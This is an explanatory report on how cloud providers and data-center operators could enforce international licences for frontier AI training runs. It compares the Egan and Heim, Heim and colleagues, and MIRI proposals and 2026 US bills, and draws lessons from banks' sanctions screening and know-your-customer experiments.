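# Cloud providers and data-center operators as enforcers of international AI licences

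## How a licence check by a compute operator would work

Companies that run data centers could check licences for advanced AI. Training a very large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers often rent them. Under a licence check, a data-center company could not allocate a large cluster to a developer until the developer had produced a valid licence for that job. Banks do something similar when they compare the parties to a payment with a sanctions list before moving the money. No international AI licence existed in December 2026, so the check remains hypothetical.

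### The terms

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP per second. In a training run, a model learns from a large body of data by adjusting its internal numbers. The size of the run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A frontier training run is one large enough to need a licence under the scheme. An AI licence is permission from a national or international authority for a named developer to carry out a defined training run.

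A compute operator is a firm or public body that runs a large cluster of AI chips, whether for customers or for itself. The most familiar kind is the cloud provider, which rents out capacity over a network. The few largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and newer, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. In colocation, the customer owns the machines and another firm supplies the building and the power. A cloud provider controls the chips and counts the hours of use, while a colocation landlord may know little more than how much electricity the tenant draws.

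*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of operators as go-betweens for regulators. Its definition of an operator includes companies such as Meta that supply chips mainly to themselves, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its use internal.

### The size of a run

Four numbers give the size of a run:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

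Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, after memory and network delays. *Estimation*, a set of method notes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts it at around 30–50% for large distributed runs. The notes apply the formula to ImageGPT, a 2020 model trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. That chip peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation the training comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

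Now take a developer that wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that is common in training. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This example run is realistic in scale because Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

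The result depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. Utilisation of 30% gives 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 50% gives 3.9 × 10^26. The number format matters more, since chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the same cluster could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. A licence that set a ceiling in FLOP without a rule for counting them would therefore be ambiguous by a factor of two. Published figures already show similar discrepancies. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the formula, with 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, gives about 38,000.

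Whether the example run would need a licence depends on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, only four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of the four would prohibit the run for its size, with ceilings of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The other two set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP and require a licence or monitoring from 10^25, but they also limit processing speed. One sets that limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, which would rule out the example run because it works at 4 × 10^19. The other allows up to 10^20, the cluster's peak speed in 16-bit operations, so it is the only one of the four under which the run could go ahead, with a licence or under monitoring. European Union law also sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only to presume that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer may contest the presumption,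 as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The example run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its third day and 10^26 on its twenty-ninth.

### From application to shut-off

The developer would first apply to the licensing authority, which would probably ask for the kinds of information sought in existing plans for national regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the demands on AI companies into four groups: notify the government before a frontier run, describe physical security and cybersecurity, report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Only developers who accepted this oversight could train potentially risky systems.

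If the application succeeded, the authority would issue the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches a licence for a related scheme, in which special hardware attached to the chips would block any large run that lacked a cryptographic licence. The developer would have to pass an audit before receiving it. The licence could expire after a set time, so that an authority could end it by declining to renew, and it could require the signatures of all or most of a group of governments. Most of this also applies to a check by an operator. For the example run, the licence might name the developer, allow 3 × 10^26 FLOP counted as 16-bit operations, and expire after four months.

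No authority issues such a document internationally. Diplomacy on AI advanced in 2026 but mostly did not address licences. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish an intergovernmental AI body based in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The headline of a Euronews article from 24 November, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), suggests that much remained to be built. National law goes further in one respect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires an export licence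 for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will serve a data center supplying large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of what it trains.

After obtaining the licence, the developer would order compute. In the simplest version that Heim and colleagues describe, the law forbids a provider from supplying compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained the relevant approval. The operator would have to verify that the licence is genuine and current, and that the customer is the company named on it.

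The second task is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the operator must find out who a customer is and who owns or controls it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what an operator might collect, including proof of incorporation, directors' names, a tax number, and the identity of anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The operator would compare the answers with government registries and, where relevant, look into any firm to which the customer sublets the compute. Egan and Heim expect this information to be easy to gather, since companies already keep it on hand for their banks. Deceptive customers are harder to check, because, as Heim and colleagues note, they can fake much of the account information that providers now hold. Heim and colleagues suggest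 borrowing from how banks treat their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports. This is expensive, but few customers order compute on this scale.

The operator would allocate the chips only after that. An order for the example run amounts to 216 million chip-hours, so the operator would easily notice it. A customer that starts small and keeps adding capacity is harder to spot, so Egan and Heim would have operators track cumulative use and check the customer before it reaches the threshold.

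During the run, the operator would track how much computation the customer used. This would need little new equipment, because cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour. Heim and colleagues distinguish two methods. The operator can estimate the total from billing records by multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to falsify the billing data. The operator can also use hardware measurements, such as counters on the chips, traffic between machines and power draw, which can be much more precise.

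Both methods yield only an upper limit on the size of any single run, because a customer can divide its hours among many jobs. Lee (2025) pointed out in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of the day could have trained more than twenty models of GPT-4's size in one month. An operator that counts 216 million chip-hours can work out the largest run the customer could have done, but does not yet know whether the customer did a run that large.

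In the last step, the operator responds to a run that exceeds its licence terms. At a steady 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the example run adds about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a developer that kept the cluster ten days too long would overshoot by some 11%, slowly enough for the operator to send a warning. If the warning failed, the operator could limit the customer's capacity, stop the job, close the account or report the customer to the regulator. Providers close accounts routinely, and Heim and colleagues rate this power as highly feasible, but an operator cannot currently cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues also distinguish detection from punishment. An operator that finds a violation might only report it, and a regulator might order a shut-off based on intelligence that the operator never had. A licensing law would have to specify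 which of these actions the operator must take, and how quickly.

### Why regulators look to operators

Requiring half a dozen firms to check licences would cover a good part of frontier AI. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

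Operators can also stop supply, which few other suppliers of AI inputs can do. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to take back. Even chips, which are physical goods, leave the seller's control after export. Rented compute stays under the operator's control throughout, and Egan and Heim stress that the operator can restrict it or shut it off at any stage.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, also support governing AI through compute but list drawbacks. Control over a scarce resource invites abuse by governments and companies. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Some specialised models with dangerous abilities may need very little compute, so a check on large orders would miss them. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than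 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold.

The number of checks would grow too. In 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described frontier training runs as something a few companies do once or twice a year. Epoch AI dates the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects, from current trends, around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP, checks would soon become routine for the authority, though their number would still be manageable for operators of this size.

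### What the check depends on

The procedure would work only under four conditions, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another.

1. The licence is genuine. The operator needs a way to confirm that the authority issued it, that it covers this developer and this run, and that nobody has since withdrawn it.
2. The operator can tell when a customer needs a licence. A single order for 100,000 chips gives itself away. An order of middling size from a customer who claims to be serving chatbot users, or who has placed similar orders elsewhere, does not.
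3. The compute passes through an operator that checks. A developer with its own data center places no order with anyone, and would have to check itself or submit to an outside inspector.
4. The law binds the operator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would oblige cloud providers to refuse compute above the threshold to unverified users and would open their records to inspectors. Without such a duty, an operator that turned away 216 million chip-hours of business could expect a less careful competitor to take it.

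## Proposals that make compute operators check licences

Proposals for licensing AI differ most in how much they entrust to data-center operators. Egan and Heim would have operators identify their largest customers and report suspicious ones to the government. Heim and colleagues would also have operators refuse service to unlicensed developers. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to postpone the most powerful kinds of AI, would leave verification to American and Chinese inspectors. The main AI bills in the US Congress in 2026 focus on developers.

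### Identifying the largest customers

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, Chinese companies could rent, over the internet, advanced chips that US export controls prevented them from buying. Egan and Heim advise against a blanket ban on such rentals because it would take business from American firms and push Chinese developers to find or build capacity elsewhere. They would rather have providers verify the identities of their largest customers so that the government can restrict the dangerous ones.

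The duty would begin at a threshold measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the strongest models of the time. Only a handful of models had reached that level. The government would regularly review the threshold with industry, and might lower it as algorithms improve or raise it if society learns to cope with AI.

The operator's running total of each customer's use would trigger warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The operator would have to cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and an unchecked customer began the example run of 100,000 chips for 90 days, the first warning would come after about two weeks, the second after a little over three and the cut-off after about four. The two weeks between the first warning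 and the cut-off would probably be enough to collect a company's papers, but might be too short to trace its owners through a chain of shell companies.

A running total also overstates the size of the final run. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that developers' experiments can bring total use to two to four times the compute of the training itself. A customer with 10^26 FLOP on its account may therefore have trained nothing larger than 2.5 × 10^25. In an identity check, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork, but a licence check could lead an operator to cut off supply at that point to a developer that had broken no rule.

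Besides the identity and ownership details, the operator would ask what the compute was for and watch for use that did not fit the answer. It would also keep a record of every large allocation that it granted or refused. Customers who matched a "high-risk" profile would go into a report to the government. The possible warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that firms may not supply with certain goods without an export licence
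- owners, directors or managers with strong ties to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- large flows of data to or from a country of concern
- an order for much more compute than the leading models need.

The last of these, unlike the others, does not depend on who the customer is. It would cover any developer, however reputable, that tried to go well beyond the current frontier, and so would give the government early notice of the runs a licensing authority would most want to examine.

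A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme. Egan and Heim want it to be able to order a provider to pause or stop supplying a customer that violates the rules, and to impose substantial penalties. They also suggest spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers. They worry that the unit would know less about computing than the firms it supervised, and recommend using outside experts to keep it from adopting the industry's point of view.

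None of this requires an AI licence, but Egan and Heim expect the customer check to support later rules. If the government made the safety commitments of leading AI companies compulsory, operators could ask for proof of compliance before granting access to a large cluster. A licence would be one form of that proof, and the operator would already be reviewing the customer's information.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

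Heim and colleagues start from the older practice of governments using private firms to apply rules to the firms' customers. Airlines, for example, must keep records on passengers, verify their identities and in some cases refuse to let them board. The paper gives compute operators four comparable roles.

As a securer, the operator protects the developer's algorithms, data and models against theft. This supports licensing indirectly, because a licence that determines who may train a model would achieve little if a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model elsewhere. The developer shares this responsibility, since the operator cannot protect against careless staff or weak passwords at the developer.

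As a record keeper, the operator stores information about who used how much compute and when. In many cases it would share this information only when a warrant or regulation required it. After an accident, investigators could then find out who had trained the system, even if the developer had kept poor records.

Verification takes more effort because the operator has to check whether what the customer says is true. A customer might claim, for example, to have used its chips to train several small models, none of which needed a licence. The operator would compare this account with the pattern of use and refer any discrepancy to the regulator. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky work, while riskier work may need continuous monitoring.

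An operator enforces licences by withholding compute. Heim and colleagues' examples include refusing service to unlicensed developers and refusing to run unlicensed models. An operator that knows its customer's name can look up whether that company holds a developer's licence. To enforce a licence for a particular training run, it must also measure how much the customer computes. To enforce a licence for a particular model, it would have to know which software is running, which it normally cannot see. Licensing developers would therefore require the least of operators, but it would also give the authority the least control over what a licensed company trained.

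An operator could slow a job or limit the number of chips it uses until the approval arrived, rather than refuse it outright. Heim and colleagues also want developers to be able to appeal and to correct violations. The US government would need new powers for most of this. Under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the paper's case study, the only customers it could make operators block were foreign ones with a record of malicious hacking.

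Heim and colleagues say more than Egan and Heim about who would watch the operator. Oversight is most needed where the operator and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Both sides profit from fast progress, so they have an unusually strong motive to agree on a false report. The paper's remedies include unannounced inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of chip sales, which would help to expose undeclared clusters. In the longer term, operators might need licences of their own, as water and energy companies do in some countries, and could lose them or their access to advanced chips for breaking the rules. This seems the strongest remedy, because an operator would be much less tempted to overlook a large customer's missing licence if doing so put its whole business at risk.

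### Why a national scheme would leak

Both papers are about US law, and both conclude that the United States could not run such a scheme alone for long. Customers can rent compute from another country without moving their staff, and the large operators already have data centers in many places. If only one country imposed checks, its operators would lose business to foreign competitors. Its government would also no longer be able to monitor the developers who left, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to leave.

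How long one country's licence checks would have worldwide effects depends on how much computing capacity exists elsewhere. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which at the time was enough for a large training run, and note that US technology companies owned most of them. They infer that even a purely American rule would have had worldwide effects at first. Those effects would shrink as other governments built their own capacity, and some might advertise the absence of checks. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies.

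Foreign customers would also have to trust the operator's government. Heim and colleagues point out that US authorities used a surveillance law in 2022 to order Microsoft to open more than 42,000 accounts, and that a 2017 law in China requires companies to assist Chinese intelligence services. An operator's detailed records on AI developers would be attractive to either government. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that the operator report to the customer's own government, which would share some information with the US government. An international licence might reduce the problem further, since an operator could confirm that the licence was valid while passing on very little about the customer.

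Both papers use the Financial Action Task Force as a model for an international institution. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Heim and colleagues see a weakness in the comparison, because most governments want to stop organised crime but do not agree about the dangers of AI. They therefore consider a "club approach", which co-author Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023. Only countries that adopted the oversight scheme would have access to the most advanced chips. This would give reluctant governments a reason to join, but it would work only while the club's members lead in making chips, and it could damage the American chip industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also depends on governments accepting inspections of their operators' records.

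Heim and colleagues offer a conceptual model but do not draft a treaty. They acknowledge that they do not examine the international aspects in detail, especially the legal ones.

### Inspectors in place of operators

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes one such treaty. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the controls. Either country could veto that body's decisions.

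The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. For further training of existing models, the limit is stricter, at 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts either the number of operations in the format the chips actually use or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not understate the size of a run by choosing a convenient number format.

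The example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would use 300 times the permitted compute, so it could not get ordinary approval. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took three times the limit to train. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

For a run between the two thresholds, the developer's government would notify the technical body in advance and give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The operator would not have to judge whether a document was genuine, because the inspectors who grant permission would be on site.

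To make this enforceable, the draft forbids clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That many H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit. Scher and colleagues chose the limit to fit the FLOP thresholds. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could carry out a small run that should have had approval, but a banned run would be impractical. Scher and colleagues expect a site with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

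Operators could keep their data centers and go on renting out chips. They might have to declare what the chips were doing, and inspectors could test the declarations by rerunning some of the work. Cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic would provide further evidence. If the technical body could not get enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off. The operator-based schemes instead let a customer that has passed the initial check keep computing until the operator notices a problem.

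Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on national or private checks. They expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, so neither would trust the word of the other's government or companies. They also argue that AI companies are in a race that none can leave on its own, and point to executives who have warned of catastrophe while continuing to build AI. Software and on-chip devices might one day let an outsider monitor a cluster remotely, but they think chip owners could probably get around current versions, and that secure ones would take another two to five years.

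Their remaining reason is an objection to licensing itself. They argue that neither a national regulator nor an international body could tell which developer should be allowed to build a superintelligent system, because nobody yet knows how to make one safe. Even an honest operator would then be enforcing a licence that the authority should not have issued.

Whether operators' checks are enough depends largely on how bad a single failure would be. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though four countries outside it have acquired weapons. Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligent system in the wrong conditions could end human life, so they would not accept a similar record for AI. Someone who expects an unlicensed run to cause serious but limited harm could reasonably prefer operators' checks, which would miss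 some runs but be much less intrusive.

The low thresholds would also make the checks more burdensome, because they would cover much smaller customers. On the draft's assumptions, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes roughly 2,800 chip-hours, or about a week on 16 chips, compared with 216 million chip-hours for the example run. Egan and Heim can promise a light burden because very few customers order compute on the scale they have in mind, and that argument would not hold for orders this small.

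The thresholds would not stay adequate by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, matching a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take only about 1.2 × 10^22. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which they admit is controversial. Egan and Heim would instead lower the threshold, which would require operators to check more and more customers.

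The treaty paper lists the kind of cloud oversight that Heim and colleagues propose among the steps governments could take now, before a full agreement. It also describes a gradual path on which the United States and China would first exchange information and give notice of large runs. The paper acknowledges that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

### The American bills of 2026

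Congress has been considering several AI bills that reportedly place safety duties mainly on developers. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the frontier-oversight core of an earlier 269-page draft. The bill's full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, which other proposals assign to developers and their evaluators, although a title is weak evidence of whom a law would bind.

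The Senate talks more clearly target AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators were discussing a duty for developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The talks had produced no public text by mid-September.

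A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful AI models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model in an emergency. The penalty for ignoring an order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies the bill covers, and it might be able to include compute operators. But an order would apply to a model that already exists and would not require anyone to check a licence before training.

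A June framework from the developer Anthropic would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Quartz (2026) reported. Under Anthropic's later draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The reported plans rely on evaluators, though an operator's billing records could help find developers who had passed 10^25 FLOP without arranging a test.

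Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. This again emphasises developers, but if a law required a developer to hold a model back and the developer refused, the government could still turn to the firm that supplied the developer's chips.

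King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) presents Senator Mark Warner's July package as a set of new rules for both frontier models and data centers. The proposals include requiring data-center operators to disclose their energy and water needs, and to meet high efficiency standards if they want to keep certain tax benefits (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). These rules would give the public more information about data centers, but they do not cover who rents the chips inside.

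Most of these bills would let the government intervene when a developer wants to release a model or has already released it. By then the operator has supplied the compute, so a licence check is useful mainly to legislators who want to control training itself. In 2026 they were still a minority in Congress.

### From design to practice

The design papers make a reasonable case that an operator could check licences, but they cannot establish that it would turn away an unlicensed customer worth billions of dollars, or that a regulator would punish it if it didn't.

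Egan and Heim themselves cite a discouraging precedent from banking. From 1972, US banks were legally required to report certain transactions, but regulators did not enforce the requirement for more than a decade, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers found more inventive ways to avoid them. A law on compute could have both effects.

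Firms can also block users who are entitled to access. In June 2026, Roll Call reports, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month. An operator that faced heavy penalties and could not quickly confirm a licence might likewise refuse customers who held a valid one.

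International inspectors would also cause difficulties. Under the MIRI draft, either power could refuse its rival's training run, and might do so to gain an advantage even when it saw no danger.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who checks | What they check | What happens on failure | Who supervises the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Customer's total compute nears a threshold, at first about the level of GPT-4 | Operator | Identity, owners, stated purpose and risk profile | Operator ends access; government can also order a pause or stop | New unit in the US Commerce Department |
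| Heim and colleagues | Compute for training above a government threshold | Operator | Identity, amount and type of computing, notification or licence | Operator refuses or limits compute and can report the customer | National regulator, perhaps through operator licences, with international coordination |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Compute above a threshold | Cloud provider | Whether the user is verified | Provider refuses compute | Inspectors with access to its records |
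| Scher and colleagues | Run above 10^22 FLOP, or cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | US and Chinese inspectors and the coalition's technical body | Code, data, training methods and use of chips | Inspectors refuse the run; technical body can pause it or require chips to stay off | The same inspectors and technical body |
| US federal proposals of 2026, in their reported terms | Varies; 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's framework | Mostly government or independent evaluators | Developers' models and safety measures | Government can block a release or order a shutdown, depending on the proposal | No reported supervision of licence checks |

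## What banks' sanctions screening has achieved

For decades, governments have required banks to identify their customers and turn away sanctioned ones, so there is a long record of how private firms behave when the law makes them check. Large banks can stop most payments to parties named on a sanctions list, at least when penalties are heavy and governments are watching. They are much worse at finding out who owns or controls a company. A licence check for AI would avoid some of these difficulties, because it would involve few customers and each would have to prove it had a licence. But governments would probably lack some of the leverage that made banks comply.

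### How a bank screens names

A sanctions list names people, companies and other bodies that firms may not do business with. The main US list comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and international banks usually apply several governments' lists. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes two checks in its *Sanctions Screening Guidance*. In customer screening, the bank compares the names of account holders and company owners with the lists when it takes on a customer and at intervals afterwards, sometimes daily. In transaction screening, it compares the parties to a payment with the lists. Banks commonly screen cross-border payments before completing them. They may leave out domestic payments, since the bank at the other end is under the same law and should already have checked its own customer.

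Screening software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are, because an exact comparison would miss misspellings and abbreviations. One common score, edit distance, counts the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into the other. Edit distance alone cannot separate harmless variants from different names. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) includes "Havin Bank Limited" among its test cases. Shortening "Limited" to "Ltd" takes four deletions and leaves the company the same, while changing "Havin" to "Haven" takes only one replacement and may name a different bank.

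The bank chooses how high a score must be to raise an alert. With a lower threshold, it catches more sanctioned parties but also stops more innocent ones. Osterrieder (2026) tells students that there is no right threshold, because the bank has to weigh its capacity to review alerts against its legal risk.

A trained employee then compares other details, such as the address or date of birth, and in some banks a second employee must agree. If the match is real, the bank freezes the money (called blocking) or refuses to process the payment, depending on the sanction, and reports the case to the authority. To save work, banks keep "good guys" lists of customers who repeatedly trigger false alerts. The Wolfsberg Group accepts that screening can never detect every sanctions risk, because people can alter a text in too many ways without changing its meaning.

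### Companies that are on no list

Banks must also refuse many companies that appear on no sanctions list. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. A memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*, calls this a "light switch" rule because a company is either fully blocked or not blocked at all.

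If two listed people each own 25% of Company A, it is blocked, and its shares in other companies count in full. A firm half owned by Company A would therefore be blocked too, although the two people's proportional stake in it is only a quarter. If one listed person owns 45% of Company B and controls it, Company B is not blocked under the rule, and its shares in other companies don't count towards blocking them. OFAC advises caution with such companies and may list them later, but a listed person who owns exactly half of a company could escape the rule by selling a few shares to a friend.

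The rule is easy to apply once the bank knows all the owners and their shares. Operators in Egan and Heim's scheme would ask only for owners with at least a quarter of the company and for anyone with substantial control, so they would not always have this information, even if the customer told the truth. If three listed people each owned 20% of a company, the company would be blocked, but none of them would reach a quarter.

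### Why foreign banks obey American lists

Banks outside the United States follow OFAC's lists largely because they need to settle payments in dollars. When two foreign banks settle a payment in dollars, the money normally passes through accounts at banks in the United States, which makes the payment subject to US law. A bank without this service, called dollar clearing, could hardly serve international companies.

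For years, some large banks kept their access to the US financial system by hiding payments for clients under sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty to breaking US sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank had moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States between 2004 and 2012 for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under sanctions. In 2006, after some Cuban payments were blocked in the United States, BNP removed the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum. It used "satellite banks" as go-betweens for Sudanese payments. A senior compliance officer warned in 2005 that nine Arab banks were using their accounts only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, but the payments continued.

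The screening software worked in the Cuban case and held up the payments until the bank altered the messages. The bank's own lawyers had told it that its conduct was illegal. Better matching would not have helped against a bank that deleted the names, nor would it help against an operator that knowingly recorded a false customer or a false number of chip-hours.

The penalties came to $8.97 billion. Most of this was a forfeiture about as large as the payments themselves, which made it far larger than any profit on them. New York's financial regulator also suspended dollar clearing for a year for the business lines most involved, and 13 employees had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer. This was the seventh major case of its kind that the Manhattan district attorney had resolved since 2009, and the seven together brought in about $12 billion.

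The district attorney, Cyrus Vance, said that the cases had fundamentally changed how all banks work. Vance was not neutral, since he had brought the cases, but payment data from 2022 give his claim some support. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union sanctioned a number of Russian banks within weeks. *The impact of sanctions on cross-border transactions* (Bandyopadhyay and Heywood, 2022) examined about 560,000 payments linked to Russia, which a network of banks had supplied for a review of its own exposure. The share of the total value going to the newly sanctioned banks fell by more than 85% between early February and late March, then stayed between 0.01% and 0.15% until the data ended in October.

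This was close to a best case for screening. The banks in the sample were worried enough about sanctions to pay for an outside review, as Bandyopadhyay and Heywood acknowledge. The targets were also well-known institutions with standard identification codes, which are much easier to match than people's names. The task was therefore more like checking for a handful of famous AI developers than searching for a hidden owner.

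### Researchers who posed as customers

Court cases show only the violations that prosecutors find. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have measured how firms respond when a suspicious-looking customer writes to them.

The research began with firms that set up companies for clients. Many of these clients want a shell company, which has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property in its own name. Under international rules, the firm must establish who really owns the company. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2010–11 the team sent 7,146 requests to 3,773 such firms in the names of 21 invented consultants. About 60% of the requests received no answer. Of the firms that replied, 22% offered a company without asking for any proof of identity.

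Rich countries did worse than the offshore centres they often criticise. A customer had to approach about 10 firms in the countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, to get an untraceable company, and more than 25 firms offshore. In the United States most firms did not answer, but over 40% of those that did asked for no identification. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms followed the rules less often when the customer's email offered to pay extra, and that a reminder of international law made no significant difference.

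The team repeated the exercise in 2020–21 with more than 5,400 requests. The share that led to an offer of an untraceable company had risen from 8.7% to 10%. The two samples differ, so the rise may not reflect worse screening, but the results certainly show no progress. In the meantime several governments had opened public registers of company owners, but they mostly accepted what owners declared without asking for proof. Findley and colleagues found that the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. A register of AI licences would be useless to operators if the authority also filled it with unverified declarations.

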